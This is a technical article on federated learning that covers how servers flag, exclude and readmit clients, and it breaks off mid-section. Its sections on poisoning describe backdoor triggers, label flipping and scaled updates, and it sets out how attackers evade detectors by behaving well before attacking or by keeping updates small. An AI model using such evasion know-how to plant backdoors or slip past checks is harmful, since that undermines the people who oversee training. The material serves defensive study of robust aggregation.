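# Readmitting Flagged Clients in Federated Learning, and the Risk of Letting Attackers Back In

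## How does a federated system flag and exclude a client?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the useful training data (typed messages, photos) are what people would rather not upload. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that such systems have scaled to millions of devices, with production use at Google, Apple and Meta.

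Because clients' data stays off the server, an operator who receives a strange update cannot inspect the dataset behind it to find out what went wrong. Many systems therefore run a detector that flags suspicious updates or clients, and some exclude a flagged client beyond the current round. Readmission means letting an excluded client influence the shared model again. The decision is hard because systems exclude honest clients as well as attackers, and an attacker can behave well until it is readmitted.

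### One round of federated averaging

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a training round into five steps. The server selects some clients, such as phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its local data. The server then aggregates their updates, dropping slow clients once enough others have reported, and updates the shared model. A typical project on phones uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds.

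The standard aggregation rule, federated averaging or FedAvg, is a weighted mean:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is client $k$'s model after local training, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total across the clients in the round. Averaging the updates and adding the result to the old model gives the same new model.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently at 1.00, and three clients. Client A has 500 examples and returns 1.10, B has 300 and returns 1.20, and C has 200 and returns 1.15. The new value is the average weighted by number of examples, 0.5 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 1.14. If C returns −3.00 instead, the average becomes 0.31, so the parameter falls sharply when it should have risen, although C holds only a fifth of the data. The formula doesn't limit how far one client can move the average. If C could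 guess what A and B were about to send, it could set the average to any value it chose. For example, it could make the average exactly zero by sending −4.55.

A Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing, is one that may send anything, whether through malice or fault. McMahan and colleagues knew that real clients would sometimes send corrupted updates, but left the problem outside the scope of their paper.

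### Poisoned updates

C's −3.00 is an example of untargeted poisoning, which aims to make the model worse overall or to stop training from converging. Other attacks have narrower aims. In label flipping, the attacker changes labels in its own training data, such as relabeling every "cat" as "dog", and then trains as normal. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to make mistakes only on inputs that contain a trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The finished model classifies ordinary cars correctly but labels any green car with the mark as a bird.

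Backdoors are harder to notice because the usual check on a model is its accuracy on clean data. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) measured the difference with an image classifier trained for 50 rounds, in which three poisoning clients together held 34.3% of the training data. When they relabelled 888 "circle" images as "donut" (nearly two thirds of all the training circles), the model misclassified 12.6% of clean circles and its overall accuracy fell to 96.48%. When they instead put a trigger on 843 images, the model classified 21.87% of triggered test images as donuts, but its clean accuracy stayed at 97.34%. That is only 0.3 percentage points below the 97.64% measured in a run where one client flipped just 31 labels, with almost no effect.

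The weak results of label flipping are consistent with evidence, cited in the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), that averaging can dilute poisoned data until they do little harm. Dilution is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who edits the update directly. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an attacker scales up its parameters to outweigh everyone else's, or keeps its update close to the benign ones to avoid notice. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment in which controlling 10% of the devices was enough to plant a backdoor, even with anomaly detectors running on the server.

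### How a detector scores an update

Most detectors compare the updates of a round with one another. The simplest rules treat each parameter separately, for example by taking the median instead of the mean. C's −3.00 then does little harm, since the median of 1.10, 1.20 and −3.00 is 1.10. Krum, a widely used rule, measures distances between whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. Other methods use cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two updates but not their length. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. FoolsGold instead looks for updates that are too similar, a sign of one attacker running many fake clients. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that each family of methods makes its own assumption about what malicious updates look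 like. Distance rules, for example, only work if the honest clients' updates cluster together.

A server with its own clean data can also test an update by measuring how it changes accuracy on a validation set. A related method, FLTrust, trains on a small clean dataset at the server and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in the same direction as the server's. In the *Federated Art Chase* experiment, FLTrust cut the backdoor's success rate from 21.87% to 1.76%.

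A detector can also compare a client with its own past. FLDetector flags clients whose updates over several rounds do not fit their earlier behaviour. This requires the server to recognise the same client across rounds.

Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, combine all of these signals, and their system shows how much rides on the details. Fifty clients train a model to read handwritten digits, ten per round, and a fifth of the fifty flip their labels throughout. The server applies each update to the current model and records the change in accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. It rejects an update whose effect lies more than 3.5 robust standard deviations below the round's median. It also rejects any update with a quality score $D$ below 0.55, where

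$$D = \frac{1+c}{2}\,\exp\bigl(-\max(0,\; r-1.5)\bigr)$$

and $c$ is the cosine similarity to the coordinate-wise median update, while $r$ is the update's length divided by the median length. An update at right angles to the median one scores 0.5 and fails, however modest its size. An update in exactly the right direction fails once it is about 2.1 times the median length. Shrestha and Joshi fixed these thresholds as reference settings and did not test how sensitive the results are to them.

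Honest clients can fail such tests too, mainly because their data differ. McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of the federated setting, where one user's data are not representative of the population. Such data are called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"). A client whose images are nearly all sevens and threes will pull the model towards sevens and threes. Its update alone may lower accuracy on a balanced validation set, even though averaging many such updates can produce a better model. Suppose client C in the example is honest but has unusual data, and returns 0.70. This is 0.4 away from A and 0.5 away from B, which are only 0.1 apart, so any distance rule will rank C as the outlier. An attacker who wanted to pull the model down gently could send the same 0.70.

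Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, also criticise cosine similarity for rewarding conformity and penalising minority clients with rare features. They found that as training converges, all clients' updates become smaller and more alike, so the malicious ones no longer stand out. In their test of Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several updates, a fifth of the clients tried to make the model classify cats as dogs. The defence worked for about 20 rounds, but the attack success rate averaged 41.97% over the next 30. A client readmitted late in training therefore returns when distance-based checks are weakest.

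### Four responses to a flag

The mildest response is to drop the flagged update without excluding the client, which starts the next round with no record against it. *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses earlier updates and rebuilds them. An update that it rebuilds badly gets a high anomaly score, and the server gives zero weight to any update that scores above the round's average. With 30% of clients abnormal in every round, accuracy was almost the same as with no attackers, though the attacks were crude, such as reversing the sign of every parameter.

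The server can instead keep the update and lower its weight. Li and colleagues' other rule replaces the share $n_k/n$ with

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}}$$

where $A_k$ is the anomaly score and $L$ sets how hard the penalty bites. They used $L=2$, so doubling the anomaly score divides a client's weight by four before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If C in the example has twice the anomaly score of A and B, its weight falls from 20% to about 6%. Its −3.00 then brings the average to 0.89, which is far better than 0.31 and still on the wrong side of 1.00.

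Shrestha and Joshi's results show the same trade-off. Weighting updates by a trust score, a number kept for each client across rounds, preserved accuracy slightly better than outright rejection when client data differed most (96.43% against 95.25%), but it let every malicious update into the average. Rejection kept out 88.55% of the malicious updates, but also nearly a quarter of the honest ones. The experiment tested only label flipping, so it doesn't show how much the malicious updates' remaining influence would help someone plant a backdoor.

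Suspension keeps a client out for some number of rounds, or until it meets a condition. A ban keeps it out for good.

If the server only drops a single update, it has no client to readmit. If it lowers a client's weight using a trust score that depends on past rounds, the client gradually regains influence as its score recovers, and nobody may ever explicitly decide to readmit it. Li and colleagues' weights don't work this way, since they depend only on the current update. A suspension needs an explicit rule for ending it. A ban rules out readmission, which is reasonable only if the flag was right and the cause is permanent.

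### Who is behind a flag

Flags are often wrong or have a temporary cause. An honest client may be flagged because its data are unlike any other client's. Such a client has nothing to fix and will look just as unusual after a suspension.

A flagged client may have had a temporary fault. Avent and colleagues list bugs in the client's data pipeline (such as inverted pixels), low-resolution cameras, labels users entered by accident, and distortion on the network. They expect such failures to be less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. Waiting helps in this case if somebody fixes the fault in the meantime.

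An attacker may also have taken over an honest participant's machine, which the owner has since cleaned. The flag was correct because the client did send poisoned updates, but continuing to exclude it wastes good data.

Lastly, the client may belong to the attacker outright. Che and colleagues describe an adversary with full knowledge of the defence that behaves well early on to build trust, then attacks once the model nears convergence. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* that attackers can game selection rules in a similar way. If a server prefers clients with small updates, an attacker can train its backdoor with a very small learning rate, and the server may then choose the attacker's client over benign ones.

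A repaired client and a patient attacker can send identical updates, and the server receives nothing else that would tell them apart. It therefore risks either readmitting an attacker or keeping out a benign client. These risks depend on the false-flag rate, $q$, which is the probability that the detector flags an honest update, and the detection rate, $d$, which is the probability that it flags a poisoned one. A run of rounds without a flag is informative only to the extent that $d$ exceeds $q$, and only if a malicious client would have attacked during those rounds.

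### Known organisations, anonymous devices and secure aggregation

The other information an operator has about a flagged client depends on the setting. Cross-silo learning, as Avent and colleagues call it, typically involves 2 to 100 identifiable organisations, most of which join every round. An operator who flags a hospital can call it and ask what happened. Each decision also matters more, because one client out of ten can do far more damage than one out of a million.

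Cross-device learning involves up to ten billion phones or sensors. The server typically uses no client identifiers, and a given device will probably take part only once in training a model. Without lasting identities, the server can't keep a trust score for a device or suspend it. *RAIN* (2026) observes that existing defences depend on identities that last from round to round, as well as on updates that the server can inspect.

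Secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) set out a cryptographic protocol for this purpose, which gives the server only the sum of the updates. As *DisAgg* (2026) explains, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 9. A sends 1.10 + 7 + 4 = 12.10, B sends 1.20 − 7 + 9 = 3.20, and C sends −3.00 − 4 − 9 = −16.00. The masks cancel when the server adds these, leaving the true sum, −0.70. (Real masks are long random vectors, and for a weighted average each client first multiplies its update by its number of examples.) The total looks wrong, but the server can't trace the problem to C.

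Google already uses secure aggregation for Gboard, its phone keyboard, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) report that Google has deployed two generations of the protocol at scale. They present a new one in which each device sends a single message instead of staying online for several rounds of exchange.

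*CQSA* (2026) states that a server that cannot read individual updates has a limited ability to spot Byzantine clients. One partial workaround is FedGT, which *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites. FedGT borrows from group testing in medicine, where a laboratory pools samples and works out from the positive pools who is infected. The server examines sums of updates over overlapping groups of clients and looks for the clients that the bad groups have in common. This gives up some privacy, since a sum over five clients reveals more about each of them than a sum over a thousand.

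## How often are honest clients excluded by mistake, and what does that cost?

An operator who never readmits anyone loses every honest client that the detector flags by mistake. The number lost depends on the false-flag rate, $q$, which ranges from zero to one half in published results. This rate tends to rise as the clients' data become more varied and as the detector becomes stricter. Some detectors also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking.

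### One screening experiment in full

Shrestha and Joshi give the most complete figures. They ran their handwritten-digit experiment for 100 rounds with each of five random seeds. They split the images among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter α controls how uneven the split is. At α = 0.5 (moderate heterogeneity), most clients hold several digits in unequal proportions. At α = 0.1 (severe heterogeneity), almost all of a client's images may be of one or two digits.

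| Mean over five seeds | No attackers, moderate | 20% attackers, moderate | 20% attackers, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates rejected by screening | – | 95.82% | 88.55% |
| Honest updates kept by screening | 89.90% | 90.30% | 76.90% |
| Final accuracy, plain averaging | 98.58% | 72.82% | 79.63% |
| Final accuracy, trust weighting alone | 98.54% | 98.41% | 96.43% |
| Final accuracy, trust weighting with screening | 98.45% | 98.37% | 95.25% |

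With moderate heterogeneity, screening stopped nearly all the poisoned updates and ended with almost the same accuracy as weighting alone. The accuracy of plain averaging collapsed in some runs but not in others, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across seeds.

Severe heterogeneity made both kinds of error more common, raising the false-flag rate from 9.7% to 23.1%. The screening variant's final accuracy was 1.2 points lower than that of weighting alone, and nearly all of this gap should come from the rejections. The variant also trims the most extreme 10% of values, but this removes nothing when fewer than ten updates survive, because the number to trim rounds down to zero. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds (about 1.5 points), so five runs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

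The runs without attackers are the hardest to reconcile with permanent bans. The screen still rejected about one update per round, and every rejected update was honest. An operator therefore can't tell from a low, steady rate of rejections whether an attacker is present.

The trust scores that the server kept across rounds separated honest clients from attackers much better than its verdicts on single updates did. With moderate heterogeneity, honest clients' scores settled near 0.48 and attackers' scores fell to about 0.03, with no overlap at the end. With severe heterogeneity, the two groups overlapped slightly. But these attackers poisoned every update they sent, which makes a long record as informative as possible.

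### How many of the rejected updates are honest?

An average round draws ten of the 50 clients, of which two are attackers and eight are honest. With moderate heterogeneity, the screen rejects 2 × 0.958 = 1.92 poisoned updates and 8 × 0.097 = 0.78 honest ones, so about 29% of the rejected updates are honest. With severe heterogeneity, it rejects 1.77 poisoned updates and 1.85 honest ones, so 51% are honest.

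In general, if a fraction $p$ of the selected clients are attackers who always attack, the honest share of rejections is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{(1-p)\,q + p\,d}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate. This share grows as attackers become rarer. If only 5% of clients were attackers, and $q$ and $d$ kept their values from the moderate case, 66% of the rejected updates would be honest. If 1% were attackers, it would be 91%. Holding $q$ fixed is reasonable here, since it hardly differed between the runs with attackers (9.7%) and those without (10.1%).

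The errors also add up over time. The server selects each client about 20 times in 100 rounds. If every honest update has the same 9.7% chance of rejection, independently of the others, an honest client's chance of at least one rejection is $1 - 0.903^{20}$, or about 87%. With severe heterogeneity it is 99.5%. After 20 turns per client, a server that banned clients at their first rejection would have excluded about 35 of the 40 honest clients with moderate heterogeneity. Shrestha and Joshi's server dropped only the rejected update and let the client take part again.

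The independence assumption is wrong, because a client whose data are unusual in one round has the same unusual data in the next. If the screen instead rejected four of the 40 honest clients 97% of the time and never rejected the other 36, the average would still be 9.7%, but those four would contribute almost nothing to the model. The actual pattern probably lies between these two cases. Shrestha and Joshi point out that their averages don't show which honest clients the screen rejected, or whether it mostly rejected those with skewed labels or small datasets.

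If detection errors are scattered at random, a wrongly flagged client will probably pass its next test, so almost any second chance will bring it back. But if the errors are concentrated on certain clients, retesting them with the same detector achieves very little. Shrestha and Joshi suggest that future systems adapt the threshold to the variety of the data, or use quarantine and probation instead of a single permanent cut-off, but they tested neither approach.

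### Strict thresholds, fixed quotas and unlucky draws

Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025), in *MURIM*, counted removed clients, which is closer to measuring exclusion than Shrestha and Joshi's count of rejected updates. Their system pays clients for taking part and removes those whose reliability score falls below a threshold. Ten of the 100 clients were "liars" who misreported their computing resources or added privacy noise outside the agreed range, but none was trying to poison the model. To detect the wrong amount of noise, the server measures how far each update goes in the direction of the global update and looks for statistical outliers. An honest client with unusual data can fail that check.

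When all the clients had similar data, no threshold removed a single honest client. The results were different when data varied. On ADULT, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, the averages were as follows:

| Reliability threshold | Honest clients removed (of 90) | Liars remaining (of 10) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 | 56.3% |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 49.0% |
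| 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 | 46.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 | 63.1% |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 | 58.9% |

A threshold of 0.20 had already removed all the liars, so raising it to 0.30 removed only honest clients, about five more of them. Accuracy varied without a trend, so the experiment shows that the stricter threshold harmed clients but shows no clear harm to the model. On two image datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, the strictest setting removed 3.8 and 3.7 honest clients, respectively. A more lenient threshold on MNIST removed no honest clients in federations of 10 to 500 clients, and in the largest it missed only 2.8 of the 50 liars. At least against this kind of cheating, then, an operator could avoid wrongful removals by tolerating a few liars.

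Some detectors reject a fixed number of updates even when every client is honest. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) set Multi-Krum to keep 13 of 20 updates. With no attackers present, it flagged 35% of the honest clients because it had to reject seven updates. When they set it to keep ten, it flagged 50%.

Bouchiha and Blanc also tested several detectors with six attackers among 20 clients. Against two backdoor attacks that began at round 60, the detectors that caught at least 95% of the malicious clients also flagged 22% to 47% of the honest ones. Against a different attack that ran throughout training, the best detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the honest clients.

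Bouchiha and Blanc explain the effect of timing by saying that late attackers have had longer to blend in. For Multi-Krum, the quota of seven rejections is a simpler explanation. While all six attackers are active, they take up six of the rejections, leaving one for the 14 honest clients. That gives a false-flag rate of 7%, which matches the measured rate when the attack began in the first round. Until a late attack begins, all seven rejections fall on clients that are behaving well, and the measured rate was 26% when the attack began at round 60.

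Random selection of clients can cause mistakes too. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, describe a defence that sorts each round's updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. If a round happens to contain more attackers than honest clients, the flags land on the honest ones. (Since the sorting always stops at two clusters, a round with no attackers also produces a suspect group.) In their example 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 20 per round. They conclude that attackers will be the majority in about a third of rounds, using the formula

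$$P\left(\mathcal{M} \ge \tfrac{C}{2}\right) \ge 1 - \bigl(4\rho(1-\rho)\bigr)^{C/2}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the number of attackers selected, $C$ is the number of clients selected and $\rho$ is the malicious share of all clients. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $C = 20$ the right-hand side is 0.34.

That figure is too high, because the bound holds only when more than half of all clients are malicious. With no attackers at all ($\rho = 0$), the formula still gives a probability of 1 that attackers make up at least half of a round. The exact binomial probability of 11 or more attackers among the 20 is about 13%, or 24% if ties count. These fall to 10% and 22% when the calculation accounts for the server drawing 20 different clients from only 100. In Shrestha and Joshi's setting, where a fifth of clients are malicious and the server draws ten, the chance of a malicious majority is below 1%.

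Flagging honest clients by mistake in even a tenth of rounds would ruin a system that banned clients after one flag. Syros and colleagues therefore keep a penalty score that falls after rounds without a flag, so an honest client flagged a few times by chance can recover.

### Who loses when the server excludes rare data?

Honest clients with unusual data risk exclusion every time, not just when they get a random bad draw. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) summarises work by Touat et al., who found that standard robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, and that this particularly affects minority groups. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports that Krum never accepted an update from clients holding certain rare examples, and argues that it tends to reject unfamiliar information from honest clients and attackers alike. *FL-CLEANER* (2025)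 says that earlier defences rely on proofs that assume similar data across clients, and perform poorly when the data differ.

*RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) calls a client with skewed data a "poor client". According to the paper, filtering out such a client makes the shared model less able to cope with new kinds of data, and the client loses the benefit of a model that reflects its own data.

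The first loss is easy to miss. One hospital might hold all of a federation's examples of a disease found in 1% of patients. If the server bans that hospital and the model never learns to recognise the disease, accuracy for those patients falls to zero, but overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could reasonably conclude that the ban was harmless.

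The client's other losses depend on what it gained from taking part. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to reputation, exclusion from future tasks, missed payments and fewer chances to collaborate, and warns that such treatment can discourage people from participating at all. It says developers should consider whether excluding a legitimate client does more harm than missing an attacker. The answer will be different for a phone keyboard than for a group of ten hospitals.

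Lifting an exclusion may not undo all of its harm. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) studied "Mavericks", clients with unusual data, and found that federated learning disadvantages them in both rewards and participant selection. The server could readmit a Maverick and still rarely select it.

A better detector would help these clients more than a more generous rule for readmission. Rare data and bad data can look the same on any one measure. For example, rare data and wrong labels both produce a high loss (the model's error on the client's data). To identify clients with wrong labels, *FedPCA* (2025) adds a second measure, a dispersion score. Clients with high loss and low dispersion probably have rare data, while those whose loss is unexpectedly high for their dispersion probably have wrong labels. This method suits honest mistakes better than deliberate attacks, because clients supply the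 measurements and an attacker could send false numbers.

In Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues' method, the server runs each client's model on a small test set, works out which parts of the input mattered to its predictions, and excludes the model if those parts differ too much from the ones that mattered to the other models. The idea is that a model trained on skewed data may perform badly but still rely on the right features.

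Methods meant to treat such clients fairly can also get them flagged. In $q$-fair federated learning (the $q$ here is unrelated to the false-flag rate), clients multiply their updates by a power of their loss, so that the model improves most for those it serves worst. At a power of one, a client with 2.5 times the typical loss sends an update about 2.5 times as long as it otherwise would. That update would normally exceed the length limit of about 2.1 times the median in Shrestha and Joshi's screen.

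*FUSE* (2026) presents a detector for this setting that uses a small trusted dataset to check whether honest training could have produced the enlarged update. Across four benchmarks and seven attacks, it rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the honest high-loss updates. The highest rate is about the same as the average that Shrestha and Joshi measured for all honest clients under moderate heterogeneity, though the tasks and attacks differ.

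### Where a wrongful ban costs the model little

When data are plentiful and similar across clients, losing a few clients does the model little harm. If each client holds the same amount of data from the same distribution, removing one leaves the expected average update unchanged but raises its variance, by 0.5% if there were 200 clients and by 11% if there were ten. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) likewise argues that its own detector's false positives matter less in practice when honest clients are the majority.

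Bouchiha and Blanc's results support this, even with moderately varied data. In one test on FashionMNIST, Multi-Krum wrongly flagged 26% of honest clients, while a method that first averages each update with its nearest neighbours wrongly flagged 13%. Both ended at 90.0% accuracy. Only the most aggressive filter they tried slowed training noticeably, and only when data differed between clients. They warn that good accuracy can hide unfair treatment of the clients whose updates the server discards.

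*Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Englund and colleagues, 2022) describes an early blacklisting test that gives a rough idea of how losing data affected a small federation. Ten clients held equal and similar shares of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs. Two were free-riders that sent the server's model back unchanged. The server banned any client that it flagged three times within ten rounds, and it had banned both free-riders by the third round. It also flagged three of the 128 honest updates, or 2.3%, but banned no honest client.

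With the ban, accuracy still ended 1.14 points below the 80.4% reached when all ten clients trained honestly, compared with 1.01 points below without it. Honest runs varied by about 0.2 points, so this single test shows no measurable effect from the ban. The free-riders' 10,000 photographs, a fifth of the data, were missing either way, which is the most likely reason for the drop of about one point. Valadi and colleagues didn't try readmitting the two clients to train properly, which might have recovered the lost accuracy.

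Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) designed *FairEquityFL* to give connected vehicles equal chances to take part in training, but the system also suspends any vehicle whose accuracy or loss worsens sharply. They acknowledge that suspensions make participation less equal, and consider this justified by the security and performance benefits. Their simulation confirmed that the system suspended the vehicles that crossed the threshold, but did not establish how many of them were malicious.

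## What rules let an excluded client return?

A system can readmit an excluded client based on its behavior only if it keeps examining the client's updates. Otherwise, it must either readmit the client after a fixed wait, regardless of its behavior, or exclude it permanently. Some published rules keep examining updates and others don't. Most keep a score for each client that worsens with every flag and improves with every clean update, but they differ in how fast the score recovers and how much a returning client can affect the model.

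Experiments with these rules rarely measured the return of excluded clients directly. They mostly reported the final model's accuracy or an attack's success rate, which also depend on the detector and the aggregation rule.

### A countdown that restarts with every flag

The simplest rule is a timer. FL-LTD, the method proposed in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, has each client report its average training loss $\ell$ along with its update. The server then works out how much the loss has changed since the previous round:

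$$\Delta_t = \frac{|\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1}}$$

The server flags a client if its loss changes by more than an upper threshold, which may be a sign of poisoning. It also flags a client whose loss is still high but barely changes, which may mean it isn't really training. A flag sets the client's counter to a fixed number $M$, and each round without a flag lowers the counter by one. While the counter is above zero, the client's update has a small weight $\alpha_{\text{low}}$ instead of 1.

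If $M = 3$, a client flagged in round 10 has a reduced weight in rounds 10, 11 and 12 and regains its full weight in round 13. With five clients and $\alpha_{\text{low}} = 0.1$, its share of the average drops from 20% to 2.4% in those three rounds. FL-LTD never fully excludes a client. Each new flag resets the counter to $M$, so the penalty for a client's tenth flag is the same as for its first.

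Because the rule measures changes in loss, it can flag a client for fixing a fault. Suppose a broken camera pushes an honest client's loss from 0.5 to 2.0, a change of 300%. When the owner fixes the camera, the loss drops back to 0.5, a change of 75%. With an upper threshold of 50%, the repair triggers a second flag and restarts the countdown. An honest client whose data are hard to learn may never regain its full weight, because it gets a new flag every round if its loss stays high and hardly moves. An attacker that flips the same labels in every round, however, may report a loss that changes no faster than any other client's.

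The test of FL-LTD used five clients, one of them malicious, and ran for 20 rounds on handwritten digits. FL-LTD reached 84% accuracy, compared with 41% for plain averaging. In the attack as described, the malicious client reports false losses, but plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, so the client's updates were presumably harmful too. The results don't include the value of $M$ or how long honest clients spent at reduced weight, so they provide little evidence of how well the timer works as a way back.

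### Ratings that end in a blacklist

Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, keep a running rating for each client instead. Their clients are vehicles that train a model to recognise road conditions from camera images, and the attackers relabel hazardous roads as safe ones. Each vehicle starts with a rating $r$ of 0.80, which changes only when the server selects it for a round:

$$r \leftarrow \begin{cases}\min(1,\; r+0.05) & \text{if the update passes}\\ \max(0,\; r-0.15\,n) & \text{if the detector flags it}\end{cases}$$

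Here $n$ is the number of flags the vehicle has had in a row. When the rating reaches zero, the server blacklists the vehicle for the rest of training.

A vehicle's rating has no effect on its influence as long as it stays above zero. The server drops the flagged update but gives the vehicle's next clean update full weight, whether its rating is 0.95 or 0.05. A vehicle can therefore return immediately after a single flag unless it has been blacklisted, which is permanent.

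A new vehicle reaches zero after three flags in a row, as its rating falls from 0.80 to 0.65, 0.35 and then 0. It takes four for a vehicle that has built up a rating of 1.00. An isolated flag lowers the rating by 0.15, which three clean updates restore, so a vehicle flagged on every fourth update can stay in indefinitely.

Whether this is lenient enough for honest vehicles depends on the false-flag rate. If the detector flags an honest vehicle at random with probability $q$, the rating changes on average by

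$$0.05\,(1-q) - 0.15\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

each time the server selects it, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1. This is positive when $q$ is below about 21%. At the two false-flag rates that Shrestha and Joshi measured with a different detector, an honest vehicle's rating would rise by 0.029 per selection (at 9.7%) or fall by 0.007 (at 23.1%). In the second case the vehicle would eventually end up on the blacklist if training went on for long enough.

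Like the method of Syros and colleagues, FedTrident's detector splits each round's updates into two clusters. It treats the denser cluster as poisoned, so it will usually keep flagging vehicles after the server has blacklisted all the attackers. A permanent blacklist would then keep growing by adding honest vehicles.

In the main experiments, 30 of 100 vehicles were malicious and the server selected 20 per round for 60 rounds, so it chose each vehicle about 12 times. With one of the six model designs, the model trained by plain averaging classified 33.0% of standing-water images as dry road. With FedTrident the figure was 3.9%, close to the 3.4% measured without an attack. This is strong evidence for the system as a whole, which also filters updates and repairs the model after a ban. The results don't show how many bans were mistaken, or what would have happened if the server had lifted them.

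### A penalty score with no credit for good behaviour

A FedTrident vehicle can save up good behaviour and spend it later, at least to the extent of one extra flag. DROP, the defence that Syros and colleagues built around clustering, rules this out. Each client has a penalty score $\pi$ that starts at zero:

$$\pi \leftarrow \begin{cases}\pi + p & \text{if the detector flags the update}\\ \max(0,\; \pi - r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

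The server's operator chooses the penalty $p$ and the reward $r$. Since the score can't go below zero, a client with a hundred clean rounds has the same score as a newcomer, and its next flag has the same effect. Syros and colleagues set this floor so that a malicious client that the detector repeatedly misses can't build up an advantage.

The paper gives two different conditions for taking part, and the choice between them greatly affects how soon an excluded client can return. The main explanation lets only clients with a score of exactly zero contribute to the model, but in the pseudocode the server excludes a client only if its score has reached a ban threshold. Suppose each flag adds $p = 3$ to a client's score, each clean round subtracts $r = 1$, and the threshold is 6. After two flags in a row, a client needs six clean rounds to return under the zero rule. Under the threshold rule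 it needs only one, which lowers its score to 5. The paper also allows a permanent ban for any client whose score passes a set limit.

The zero rule is hard on honest clients when mistakes are common. If the detector flags an honest client at random with probability $q$, and $p$ is $k$ times $r$, the share of its updates that count towards the model settles at

$$1 - \frac{kq}{1-q}$$

With $k = 1$, this is 89% at a false-flag rate of 9.7% and 70% at 23.1%. With $k = 3$, it is 68% and 10% at the same rates. If the false-flag rate is 25% or more, a client with $k = 3$ collects penalties at least as fast as it can clear them, and contributes almost nothing in the long run. An operator who raises the penalty to deter attackers could therefore exclude most honest clients without banning any of them.

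The server still selects an excluded client, has it train and sorts its update into a cluster, but leaves the update out of the average. The client can clear its penalty this way, because its return depends on evidence gathered during the exclusion. The drawback is that the client does training that the model doesn't use.

Syros and colleagues tested a lighter version, DROPlet, which uses only the clustering and the penalty scores. When a fifth of clients were malicious and clients held similar data, it cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.1% if the attackers poisoned 2.5% of their data. If they poisoned 1.25%, the success rate was 91.3%. At that level, the poisoned updates are too similar to honest ones for the clustering to separate them, so the attackers can avoid penalties. The tests measured accuracy and attack success, not how long clients took to return.

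### Ignoring a node's model while keeping it connected

Some federations have no server at all. In Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *RepuNet*, each participant, or node, sends its model to its neighbours and keeps its own reputation score for each of them. It measures how similar a neighbour's model is to its own, what fraction of the parameters changed, how late the model arrived and how many messages the neighbour sent. Each measure gives a value from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum of the four gives the round's score $S_t$. The new reputation combines this score with the earlier reputations:

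$$R_t = \sum_{s<t} \omega_s R_s + \omega_t S_t$$

The weights $\omega$ add up to one. A node can also include the average opinion of its other neighbours. In the typical configuration, the node discards a neighbour's model for that round if the neighbour's reputation is below 0.6. Otherwise it includes the model in its average, weighted in proportion to the reputation. The neighbour stays connected throughout and the node recalculates its reputation every round, so its model is accepted again as soon as its reputation rises above the threshold.

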